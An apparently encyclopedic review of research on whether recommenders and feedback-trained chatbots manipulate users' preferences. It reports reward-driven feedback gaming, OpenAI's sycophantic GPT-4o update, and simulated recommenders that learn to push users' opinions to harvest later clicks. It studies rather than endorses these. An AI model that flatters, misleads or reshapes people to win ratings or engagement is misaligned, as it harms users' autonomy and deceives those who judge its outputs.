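# Empirical evidence on preference manipulation by recommenders and feedback-trained language models

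## What counts as a preference shift and as manipulation

A recommender system picks the posts, videos or products that a person sees on an online platform. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Companies tune both kinds of system on signals from people, such as clicks, viewing time and ratings. A system can collect more of these signals by serving people better, or by changing them, for instance by drawing them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy or convincing them that a poor answer was a good one. Changing people in these ways is commonly called preference manipulation, and researchers have looked for it in laboratories, in simulations and on live platforms. Their results are hard to compare, partly because the studies measure different things and "manipulation" has no agreed definition.

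### How these systems learn from people

Meta has published an account of how Facebook orders its Feed. The system gathers new posts from a user's friends, Groups and Pages, then uses more than 100 models to predict how likely the user is to click on each post, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It combines these predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. Engineers generally train such models on records of past use, such as whether a given person clicked on a given post. When X released its ranking code in January 2026, the trade news site PPC Land reported that X's system also ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement and that X had removed every hand-engineered feature.

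Engagement is user activity that a platform tracks, such as clicks, viewing time or return visits. It is an imperfect measure of value, and platforms know this. Meta, for example, also asks users whether a post was "worth your time" and predicts their answers for other posts. Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that executives care most about long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up substantial engagement for it.

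A myopic recommender picks each item for its immediate expected engagement, without accounting for later effects on the user. A long-horizon recommender maximizes a discounted sum of engagement over many steps, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the engagement at step t and the discount factor γ sets how much future engagement counts. With γ = 0, only the present click counts. With γ = 0.95, a click twenty steps ahead still has about a third of the weight of a click now.

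Suppose a viewer likes cooking videos, and the platform has ten times as many good videos about politics. A myopic recommender, which maximizes immediate clicks, shows cooking videos. A long-horizon recommender, which maximizes total engagement over time, may do better by showing a run of political videos first, even if it loses a few clicks at first, if those videos change the viewer so that they click more next month. Nobody has to program this strategy, because later engagement counts towards the total however the recommender gets it.

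Long-horizon systems usually rely on reinforcement learning. At each step the system receives a description of the situation (the state), takes an action and gets a number back (the reward). The training algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions with higher reward more likely. In a recommender, according to *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), the state typically summarizes recent clicks, the action is a recommendation, and the reward comes from clicks or likes. In a chatbot, the action is a written reply. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT by giving the model a prompt, rating its responses with several reward signals, and updating the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The algorithm uses only the rating, so it reinforces a reply that fooled the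 rater as strongly as a correct reply with the same score.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a long-horizon recommender in full service at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The system is trained mainly to shorten the time until a user next opens the app, summed over future sessions with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. It learns how to weight eight existing scoring models, which predict things like watch time and follows, rather than choosing videos directly. In a live test with randomly split users, it raised the frequency of app openings by 0.45% over a conventional tuning method, but the test did not measure whether users' tastes changed.

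Many systems fall between the two types. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pinterest, describes reinforcement learning as still difficult to deploy because it needs large amounts of interaction data and must choose among an enormous number of possible actions. The paper's alternative gives ordinary ranking models extra credit for what a user does later in the same session, such as saving or downloading an image. This method looks further ahead than the next click, but not nearly as far as Kuaishou's.

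With language models, it matters a good deal who rates the replies. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company pays people to judge replies, fits a reward model to their judgements, and trains the language model to score well on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that this already gives the model an incentive to win approval by any means available. For example, an authoritative tone may get wrong answers past the raters. Still, a paid rater follows instructions and usually has no personal stake in the conversation. A company can instead train on end users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in which case the person giving the reward is also the one the reply flatters, comforts or misleads. OpenAI added a reward signal of this kind to an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. Earning good ratings in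 ways that do not serve the rater is called feedback gaming.

### Five quantities that studies run together

A preference shift is a change over time in what a person would choose or value, as distinct from a change in what they are shown. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from related measurements.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example: political video |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | What the platform puts in front of a person | Number of political videos in the feed |
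| Behaviour | What the person does with it | Minutes of political video watched |
| Beliefs | What the person takes to be true | Who is ahead in the polls |
| Stated attitudes | What the person reports favouring or opposing | Rating of a party in a survey |
| Preferences | What the person would choose or value, given the same options | Politics or football, from a fixed menu |

Take a viewer who joins a video platform and after a month watches twice as much political video as in her first week. It is tempting to conclude that the platform has given her a taste for politics. Plenty of duller explanations fit the same record:

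- The feed contains more political video, and she watches the same fraction of it as before.
- An election is coming, so creators publish more of it.
- She liked politics all along, and the system needed a month of clicks to find out.
- She spends more time on the platform overall, and every category has grown.
- She used to watch the same programmes on television.
- The rest of the feed has got worse.
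- She has heard that a proposed law would raise her rent. Her beliefs have changed, and she cares about her money exactly as much as before.

The average preference across users can shift without any individual's preferences changing. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish a change in who uses a system from a change in what a given user is interested in. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, which makes its average reader look more extreme.

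These problems affect anyone reading platform data. Wang and colleagues looked for signs that a lightly engaged Pinterest user was about to become a regular one. In one analysis, clicks were positively associated with that change. The association turned negative once the team divided clicks by the number of images shown and compared the result with each user's own baseline. Much of the raw count had reflected shallow browsing.

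Even clean data on behaviour may not show what people prefer. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who each click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the cover photos, so an article on federal politics would probably interest only Alice. Kasirzadeh and Evans also say in a footnote that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This is harmless in a simulation where one variable stands for all four, but in real people they can differ. Studies of chatbots often measure beliefs instead of preferences. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface meant to warn users of manipulative tactics, and measures the effect by the shift in users' beliefs.

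Better evidence of a change in taste would come from offering people the same menu before and after they use the platform, away from its ranking, and comparing them with a group that used something else. An induced preference shift is the part of the change that the system caused, and its size depends on whether the comparison group used a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) choose a random recommender and count the changes it produces among their "safe shifts", which they treat as acceptable. They also concede that their "preferences" are a hidden variable behind momentary choices, which is poorly suited to capturing what someone wants in the long term.

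### What manipulation adds to influence

Every recommender influences people, as does every textbook, so influence alone is not manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider four criteria that might distinguish manipulation from other influence: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise its reward in training. In a causal diagram, a path then runs from the system's action to its reward through the person's mind or behaviour. A longer horizon creates more such paths, because some effects, such as addiction, take many recommendations to produce.

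The paper says a system has intent if one can understand it as engaged in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". This definition is meant to distinguish systematic patterns from accidents, not to make a claim about machine minds. One proposed test is to change how the system's actions affect people and watch whether its behaviour adapts to maintain its influence. There is no consensus yet on how to run such a test on a large model, whose internal representation of the world is hard to interpret.

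Manipulation is covert, meaning that it influences a person without their knowledge. In both persuasion and coercion the person knows about the influence, but they assent to it only in persuasion. It is less clear what a manipulated person must be unaware of, since few users could explain how a feed ranks posts and even designers do not fully understand their models. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* bases its definition on covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the terms of the EU's ban on manipulative techniques, accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

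Harm is the hardest criterion to define without taking sides, because somebody has to decide which changes in a person are bad. For political views, that decision is itself political. But a definition that leaves harm out could count helpful systems as manipulative. A tutoring program that orders maths exercises so that students learn faster has an incentive to change what they know, and it needs that incentive to be useful.

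Carroll, Chan and colleagues do not settle on a final definition. Of the four, intent in their thin sense is probably the most useful for interpreting experiments, because it distinguishes a system that affects its users from one that pursues the effect. Krueger and colleagues draw this distinction more finely. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learning algorithm would find the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. For example, a myopic recommender might predict clicks more accurately if its moderate readers left, so an incentive to drive them away is present. The incentive stays hidden because training takes no account of who comes back. An outer round of tuning that keeps whichever version scored best over several weeks can reveal it without any change to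 the stated objective.

An effect on users is therefore not enough to show that a system pursued it. A myopic recommender can turn someone's passing interest into a lasting one by catering to it, even if nothing in its training rewards the change. Angry posts may spread because a ranking model has learned that anger gets clicks. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that plausible, but they add that network dynamics and supply and demand probably account for part of the spread. To show pursuit, an experimenter has to vary the training objective or the horizon, hold everything else fixed, and find that the influence grows when it is rewarded. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" only for the pursued case, in which a recommender changes people's opinions to increase later engagement.

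### Grades of evidence

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts 144 studies by whether their data came from real users or from a model, and by whether they compared groups given different recommendations. For manipulation, it helps to split the field slightly further, into five grades.

Simulation comes first because it needs the fewest resources and gives the most complete picture. Researchers write or train simulated users, let a recommender or chatbot learn from them, and observe how their preferences change. Only a simulation makes those preferences directly visible. It also suits tests for pursuit, since the experimenter controls the reward. Its weakness is that the researchers decide how the simulated users can change. Krueger and colleagues say that users in their environment shift "by construction", and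 that their experiments concern how far the training method increases the shift.

Laboratory experiments study real people, but the influence is usually artificial. Researchers choose a set of ratings or replies, randomly assign which ones each participant sees, and ask questions afterwards. These experiments can show that a certain kind of influence affects people, but they leave open whether any deployed system has learned to exert it and whether the effect outlasts the session.

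Observational audits study a live platform from outside. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), a review of how people and recommenders shape each other, lists the usual tools: browser loggers, data interfaces that platforms provide, volunteers who follow instructions, and bots that imitate users. Bots have no tastes to change, so bot audits measure only exposure. Volunteers' logs record human behaviour, but all the mundane explanations for the political viewer apply to them too.

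Randomized field experiments, which give real users different versions of a real system, are the best evidence on what a deployed recommender causes. Cunningham reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show substantially higher long-run retention than users with chronological ones. Platforms run such tests routinely but rarely let outsiders see the results. Pappalardo and colleagues note that people in the control group still read what their friends in the treatment group share, so the control group is never completely unaffected by the treatment. Most company tests also measure behaviour, because that is what the company wants to know about.

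The last grade is an incident in a deployed system. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of good advice. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. An incident like this can't be a laboratory artefact, but its causes are harder to identify, because the update bundled several changes and OpenAI offered only an early assessment of how they had combined. Users in small A/B tests before the launch seemed to like the new model, but OpenAI later concluded that the tests had lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

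## Experiments with people before 2016

Researchers who simulate recommenders often cite a handful of experiments published between 2003 and 2015 as evidence that recommendations change real people. Carroll and colleagues, for instance, open their 2022 paper by citing an experiment on television ratings and another on search rankings as evidence that content affects preferences. They cite a third, on Facebook posts, as evidence that it affects mood, and list a study of film ratings among earlier work on influencing shoppers' preferences. In all four, the researchers changed what people saw and found that people's answers or posts changed too, but it is less clear that their preferences changed.

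### Displayed ratings as anchors

Many sites show a predicted rating next to a film and later ask viewers for their own. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested whether the prediction affects the viewer's rating. They asked people to re-rate films. Without a prediction, people gave much the same rating as before. When shown a prediction set one point above or below their earlier rating, they tended to shift their new rating in the same direction. However, users could detect systems that manipulated predictions.

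However, these people were rating films from memory, and someone who has half forgotten a film may reasonably use the number on the screen as a guide. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, avoided this problem by having people watch a television episode in the laboratory and rate it immediately. They expected to find anchoring, a bias in which people start from a number in front of them and adjust too little. In the best-known demonstration, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune produce the number, and it still affected their estimates of how many African countries were in the United Nations.

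The team's 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, gives figures for three experiments. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them read that a recommender system predicted they would rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, but the researchers had made up both numbers. Viewers who saw 4.5 beforehand rated the episode 3.48 on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw 1.5 beforehand and 3.22 for a control group that saw no number. The 0.70-point gap between the first two groups was about 0.7 times the standard deviation of individual ratings (Cohen's d = 0.71).

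The second experiment used a working recommender to predict how each of 197 people would rate a show they had not seen. The researchers displayed the true prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. Because people watched different shows, the researchers measured "rating drift", the person's rating minus the system's true prediction. Drift averaged +0.40 with the raised prediction and −0.12 with the lowered one, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations.

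In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 50 jokes to train the system, then rated 40 more while seeing its predictions. Ten of those predictions were genuine, and the researchers had shifted the other 30 up or down by as much as 1.5 points.

| Change to the displayed prediction | Average rating drift |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| None | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.07 |
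| +1.0 | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.53 |

For a joke with a true prediction of 3.0, the average drift of +0.53 implies a rating of 3.53 when the screen shows 4.5. When it shows 1.5, the implied rating is 2.47. A 3-point difference in the displayed number therefore changes the rating by 1.06 points, or about 0.35 points per displayed point. This average covers very different people, as the correlation between the change in the display and the drift ranged from −0.27 for one participant to 0.87 for another. The same calculation gives smaller effects for television, about 0.23 points in the sitcom experiment and 0.17 in the one with the working recommender.

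Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. When shown no prediction, people rated jokes an average of 0.04 points below what the recommender predicted, which would put the joke above at 2.96. A mistaken prediction of 4.5 would therefore be off by 1.54 points. But once people have seen the 4.5, they rate the joke 3.53, so the error appears to be only 0.97. The recommender may then be trained on the distorted rating. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting such ratings afterwards is very difficult, most likely because the effect of anchoring varies across users and items.

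### What a changed rating means

Suppose a viewer sees a predicted rating of 4.5 for a sitcom and gives it 3.5, when she would otherwise have given it 3. Perhaps she enjoyed it exactly as much and the number only affected how she filled in the form. Or she may have decided that the show was better than she had thought, because a system with data on her tastes predicted she would like it. She may even have started to like sitcoms more, which is the only one of these changes that would be a preference shift.

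The timing of the display gives some evidence for a reporting error. Some participants saw the made-up rating only after the episode had ended, too late to affect how they watched. Among them, the gap between the ratings given by the high and low groups was 0.55 points, not significantly different from the 0.70 among people who saw the number first. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that anchoring probably happens when people decide on their answer. But with about 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of timing.

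Later laboratory work by the same team also suggests that the effect comes partly from how people report their preferences. Adomavicius and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that graphical displays of recommended ratings produced less bias than numerical ones, although no design removed it completely. One cause was "scale compatibility", meaning that people can easily reuse a recommended number out of five when giving their own rating out of five. If the recommendation had changed people's taste, the format probably would not matter so much.

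Other evidence fits a change in belief about quality. Among sitcom viewers who read that the recommender was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative, the gap between the high and low groups was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The team concludes that people respond to the system's perceived reliability as well as to the number itself. That is plausible, but the workshop data support it only weakly. Based on the published group sizes and standard deviations, the gaps of 0.70 and 0.25 differ by about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

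Adomavicius and colleagues could answer the charge that they measured only a reporting error, because they describe the displayed rating as an anchor for a "constructed preference". On this view, which comes from research on decision-making, people often have no stored opinion of a show and form one when asked, so there may be no true rating for the anchor to distort. The television experiments ended with a rating and a short survey, so they did not test whether the effect lasts. A researcher could test this by removing the number and asking again a week later, or by offering the viewer a choice between another episode and something else. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) later planned a field experiment on the film site MovieLens to separate the ways recommendations affect what people watch.

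### Emotional words on Facebook

The Facebook experiment was much larger than the laboratory studies, and its effects were much smaller. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports a week-long experiment in January 2012 on the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of emotional words. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. On a given visit, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the feed, depending on the user. Two control groups had similar proportions of posts left out at random.

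The researchers measured the words in people's own status updates. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points.

The largest of these effects has a Cohen's d of 0.02, compared with 0.71 for the sitcom ratings. The smallest value in the paper, 0.001, is probably a misprint, because the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.01. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge the effects are small but argue that they matter at Facebook's scale. They estimate that even the smallest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

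Kramer and colleagues also interpret the results as a change in people's emotions, but they measured only the words in people's posts. Someone may hold back a cheerful post because friends seem to be having a bad week, without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues argue against simple mimicry because removing negative posts also increased positive words. But that would also happen if people were matching their posts to their friends' mood. Even a real change in mood would not show that people's preferences had changed, whether about Facebook or anything else.

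Nobody appears to have openly repeated the feed manipulation at this scale, but a study of rainfall provides related evidence. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) used data from millions of Facebook users. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and also affected the posts of their friends in cities where it was not raining. This supports the idea that emotional expression spreads between friends, but it does not test what happens when a platform changes the feed.

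The journal that published the Facebook experiment later added a notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. In it, Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The notice did not dispute the results.

### Search rankings and undecided voters

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) makes the largest claims about preferences. It reports five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants looked up candidates using search results ordered to favour one candidate, and said whom they would vote for. According to Epstein and Robertson, biased rankings can shift voting preferences by 20% or more. The percentage is relative to the candidate's support before the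 search, so a rise from 50 supporters to 60 counts as 20%.

They report much larger shifts in some demographic groups, as high as 80%. The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research for reporters, notes that the most vulnerable group differed from one experiment to the next. The 80% figure may be too high, because anyone who compares many subgroups and picks out the largest effect will tend to overestimate it.

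Epstein and Robertson also found that they could mask the bias in search results so that participants showed no awareness of it. In an experiment with more than 2,000 people from all 50 US states, 8.6% recognized the bias, and their preferences shifted further on average than those of the other participants. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication, gives excessive trust in computers as a possible reason. A simpler possibility is that people who read the top results most carefully were more likely to notice the slant and also took in more of the slanted material. The researchers did not randomly assign awareness, so the comparison cannot show whether a warning would help.

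The effect has held up in several further experiments. Epstein and Robertson (2016), in *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, reproduced it. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, reproduced it again with 3,600 people in 39 countries while testing designs meant to reduce it. Epstein and Robertson also ran the original study, so both papers are weaker confirmation than work by an unconnected team would be. The close replication reports that researchers have partially or fully replicated the effect many times since 2015. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a later study, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences.

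Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a choice. But an undecided voter who reads mostly favourable pages about a candidate may change her vote because her beliefs have changed, without any change in what she values. Epstein and Robertson also suggest calculating the margin of victory below which biased rankings might decide an election. Applying that calculation to a real vote requires assuming that a shift measured in an experiment would last until polling day, despite everything else voters see and hear before then.

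### Effects that no system had learned

In all four experiments, the researchers decided how to influence people. They moved a rating by a fixed amount, removed posts with certain words or put one candidate's pages first. No recommender tried different options and learned which worked, so the experiments cannot show user tampering.

Only the later experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues used a working recommender's predictions. In the television experiment, the true predictions had no detectable effect on average. Rating drift was 0.13 for people who saw the true prediction and 0.14 for people who saw none. Anchoring would produce roughly this result, since an accurate prediction is already close to the rating the person would have given. The large effects appeared when the researchers falsified the prediction.

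Even so, a learning system could exploit some of these effects. If it were rewarded for high ratings, it could gain about a third of a point for every point it added to the prediction displayed for a joke. In the Facebook experiment, people wrote 3.3% fewer words when the researchers removed positive posts from their feeds, but only 0.3% fewer when they removed negative ones. A ranking system rewarded for how much people write, which is a form of engagement, would therefore have had an incentive to keep positive posts in the feed. As a side effect, people's own posts would have become slightly more cheerful.

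## Simulated recommenders that change their users, 2018 to 2023

None of these experiments with people tested whether a recommender would learn to influence its users if it gained by doing so. Several teams tested this with simulated users, and their results depend heavily on the rules they wrote for how those users' preferences change.

### Fixed tastes and drifting tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) used one of the earliest of these simulations to study what happens when engineers retrain a recommender on clicks that its own earlier recommendations helped to produce. Their paper, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, appeared at the RecSys conference in 2018. Each simulated user has a fixed "utility" for every item, meaning how much the user would get out of it, so the users' preferences can't change.

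Users know 98% of this utility on average before they choose, and they choose one item per round. They multiply each item's known utility by n^(−0.8), where n is its place in the list, and choose the item with the highest product. For the second item this factor is 0.57, so a user chooses it over the top item only if its known utility is at least 1.74 times as high.

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users under four standard types of recommender, a random one, and an "ideal" one that ranks items by each user's true utility. They trained each recommender either once or after every round. Users' choices grew more alike, and repeated training strengthened the effect. According to *T-RECS* (2021), a paper about a toolkit for such simulations, the choices became more alike than they would have under the ideal recommender. This convergence did not increase utility, and it was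 greater among users with lower relative utility.

These results all came from simulated users with fixed tastes. Chaney and colleagues accept that recommenders may affect what people choose without changing their underlying preferences, especially over short periods. So if everyone on a platform starts watching the same few shows, the ranking alone could explain it.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, allow simulated users' preferences to change. They also distinguish filter bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. In a filter bubble, a recommender shows users a limited selection. In an echo chamber, repeated exposure to an item or category strengthens or weakens a user's interest in it. By these definitions, simulated users with fixed tastes can be in a filter bubble but not in an echo chamber.

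The paper is mathematical and treats interest as a dynamical system, in which the next value depends on the present one. The system "degenerates" if interest runs to an extreme. For example, a viewer's interest in cookery might rise a little after each video she likes and fall a little after each one she doesn't. The more interested she is, the more likely she is to like the next video, so small early differences can grow until she watches nothing else or loses interest altogether.

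Jiang and colleagues derive sufficient conditions for users' interests to degenerate under several models of how those interests change, then use them to study the recommender's role. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) reports their finding that random exploration and a large pool of candidate items slow degeneration. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) extends earlier results of this kind to users whose interests also shift at random.

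In these models, a user's interest can become extreme because of how it responds to exposure, whether or not the recommender benefits from the change.

### Two unit tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own outputs. The change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm reduces collisions and so changes the data it receives. A recommender's inputs include its users, so the shift may be in who visits or in what they like.

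The team built two very small "unit tests", named after the short checks programmers run on a single piece of code, to see whether a system would exploit such shifts even when its designers meant it to ignore the future. In each test, a system can do well in the intended way or take a shortcut that works by changing its own future inputs, and it fails if it takes the shortcut.

In one test, the system predicts two random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The penalty is the squared error, so predicting zero for both minimises the expected error in any single round. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the first number's variance from the error in the next, so it lowers the total expected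 error over the two rounds whenever that variance is above about 0.25.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In this version, a single system plays against its own previous move. Whatever its previous move, defecting rather than cooperating raises its reward by half a point in the current round and lowers it by one point in the next. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, and always defecting averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so a properly myopic system should defect.

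Cooperation counts as failure in this game because it means giving up reward now for a better position later, much as a recommender might give up clicks now to have a more profitable user next month.

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. It adjusts the system to reduce its error, or increase its reward, on the current round. The benefit of the shortcut arrives one round later, when the training method no longer connects it with the prediction or move that produced it, so training doesn't reinforce the shortcut.

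Population-based training often failed. This method trains many copies of a system side by side. After each interval of a set number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Suppose one copy happens to cooperate often. Its earlier cooperation raises its score at the end of the interval, so the method duplicates it and cooperation spreads. Larger populations failed more often because they are more likely to contain such a copy, and shorter intervals increased failures by giving the method more chances to select one.

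Population-based training failed even when it compared the copies after every round, so a longer time scale can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method also picks up a correlation between cooperation and reward, because a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too and is benefiting from that.

The same correlation can lead a single system with γ = 0 to behave non-myopically. The team tested Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. Because the system mostly repeats its last move, its estimates come largely from rounds in which it cooperated after cooperating, which pay 0, or defected after defecting, which pay −0.5. Cooperating can therefore appear to be the better action. In 10 of 30 runs, the system settled into cooperating most of the time. To get this result, the researchers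 had to start the runs with one stored memory of losing by defecting. Without such a start, the system always learned to defect. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, although these runs are weak evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called "context swapping", which trains several systems in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every system to a different copy at each step. A system that cooperates then leaves itself worse off and helps the competitor that takes its place, so population-based training no longer favours it. In both unit tests, swapping reduced use of the shortcut to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20% in one setting.

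### Drift in a simulated news service

The team then tested the same training methods in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender picks the top article, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click. Two things change after each visit:

- The user type becomes more or less likely to return, in proportion to its interest in the top article.
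- Its interest in that article's topic rises by 0.003, and the program then rescales all ten interests so that their squares still sum to one.

Because of the rescaling, when interest in one topic rises, interest in the others falls. A user type with equal interest in all ten topics starts at 0.32 for each on this scale. By the paper's update rule, after the service has put one topic on top 300 times, interest is about 0.84 in that topic and about 0.18 in each of the others.

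Users in this simulation drift under any recommender, so Krueger and colleagues compared training methods. They ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, which in this case kept whichever of 20 copies of the recommender predicted clicks most accurately. They measured drift in interests by the angle between a user type's original and current interests, and drift in the audience by how far the mix of user types had moved from the starting mix.

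With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the audience changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single user type.

A more accurate recommender might cause more drift however it is trained, so the study compared the methods at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training produced more drift of both kinds than ordinary training, but at low accuracy it produced less. The researchers infer that only fairly strong systems can exploit the incentive. The pattern held under other settings as long as the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

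Context swapping did not significantly reduce the drift in the news service. The 20 copies of the service begin with the same users but then diverge, so a recommender that has learned to predict one audience may do badly when it moves to another. In the unit tests, all copies of the environment work alike, so whatever a system has learned in one applies in the next. When the team used swapping with ordinary training in the news service, it mainly slowed learning. A company that rotated recommenders among groups of users would probably have the same trouble, unless the groups stayed similar.

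### A path through the user's opinions

In a paper first released in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans studied recommenders that are supposed to plan ahead, unlike the news service's recommender, which was supposed to ignore the future. They began with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the system's decisions and rewards are marked.

A simple diagram of a recommender has one kind of path. The recommendation affects the state, and the state determines the reward. But two people with identical click records, like Alice and Bob in the paper's example, may react differently to the next article. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable, θ, for the user's preferences, opinions and interests. It affects what the user clicks, and recommendations affect it in turn. This creates a second route to reward:

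recommendation → hidden opinions → later clicks → later reward

A system has an "instrumental control incentive" on any variable that lies on such a path, because its actions can affect its reward through that variable. It has an "instrumental goal" if changing the variable in a particular way would also increase the expected reward. When the variable describes the user, the system can then increase its expected reward by changing the user.

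In the paper, user tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions at some step. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. The second definition captures pursuit well because it depends on whether the behaviour changes when the influence is removed.

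### Thirty political posts

To see whether a recommender would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a service that shows a user 30 political posts in a row. Each post comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Three numbers stand for the user's hidden opinions, namely the probabilities of clicking on a post from each source. Training used five users:

| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
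|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Opinions change by a single rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the program multiplies the probability that she clicks on left-wing posts by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, averaging 1.055. Likewise, seeing a left-wing post makes a right-wing user more likely to click on right-wing posts. The centrist's opinions never change. The researchers capped the probabilities at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic for a user to click on everything from her own side. The rule was inspired by research in which contact with opposing views made people more polarized, though the evidence on real people is mixed.

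The recommender's input is six counts, the number of posts it has shown from each source and the number of those the user clicked. It has no access to these probabilities. It receives one point per click, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first. Q-learning estimates the total points still to come for each combination of counts and each possible next post.

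Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested the trained recommender in 10,000 episodes with each user. With the left-wing users, it followed a sequence of three phases:

1. For about the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had.
2. For about the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them.
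3. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often than at the start.

The recommender did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist is a useful control because no recommendation could change that user's opinions, and the recommender showed posts in proportion to the user's initial tastes. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not included in training, and again when the researchers retrained the recommender.

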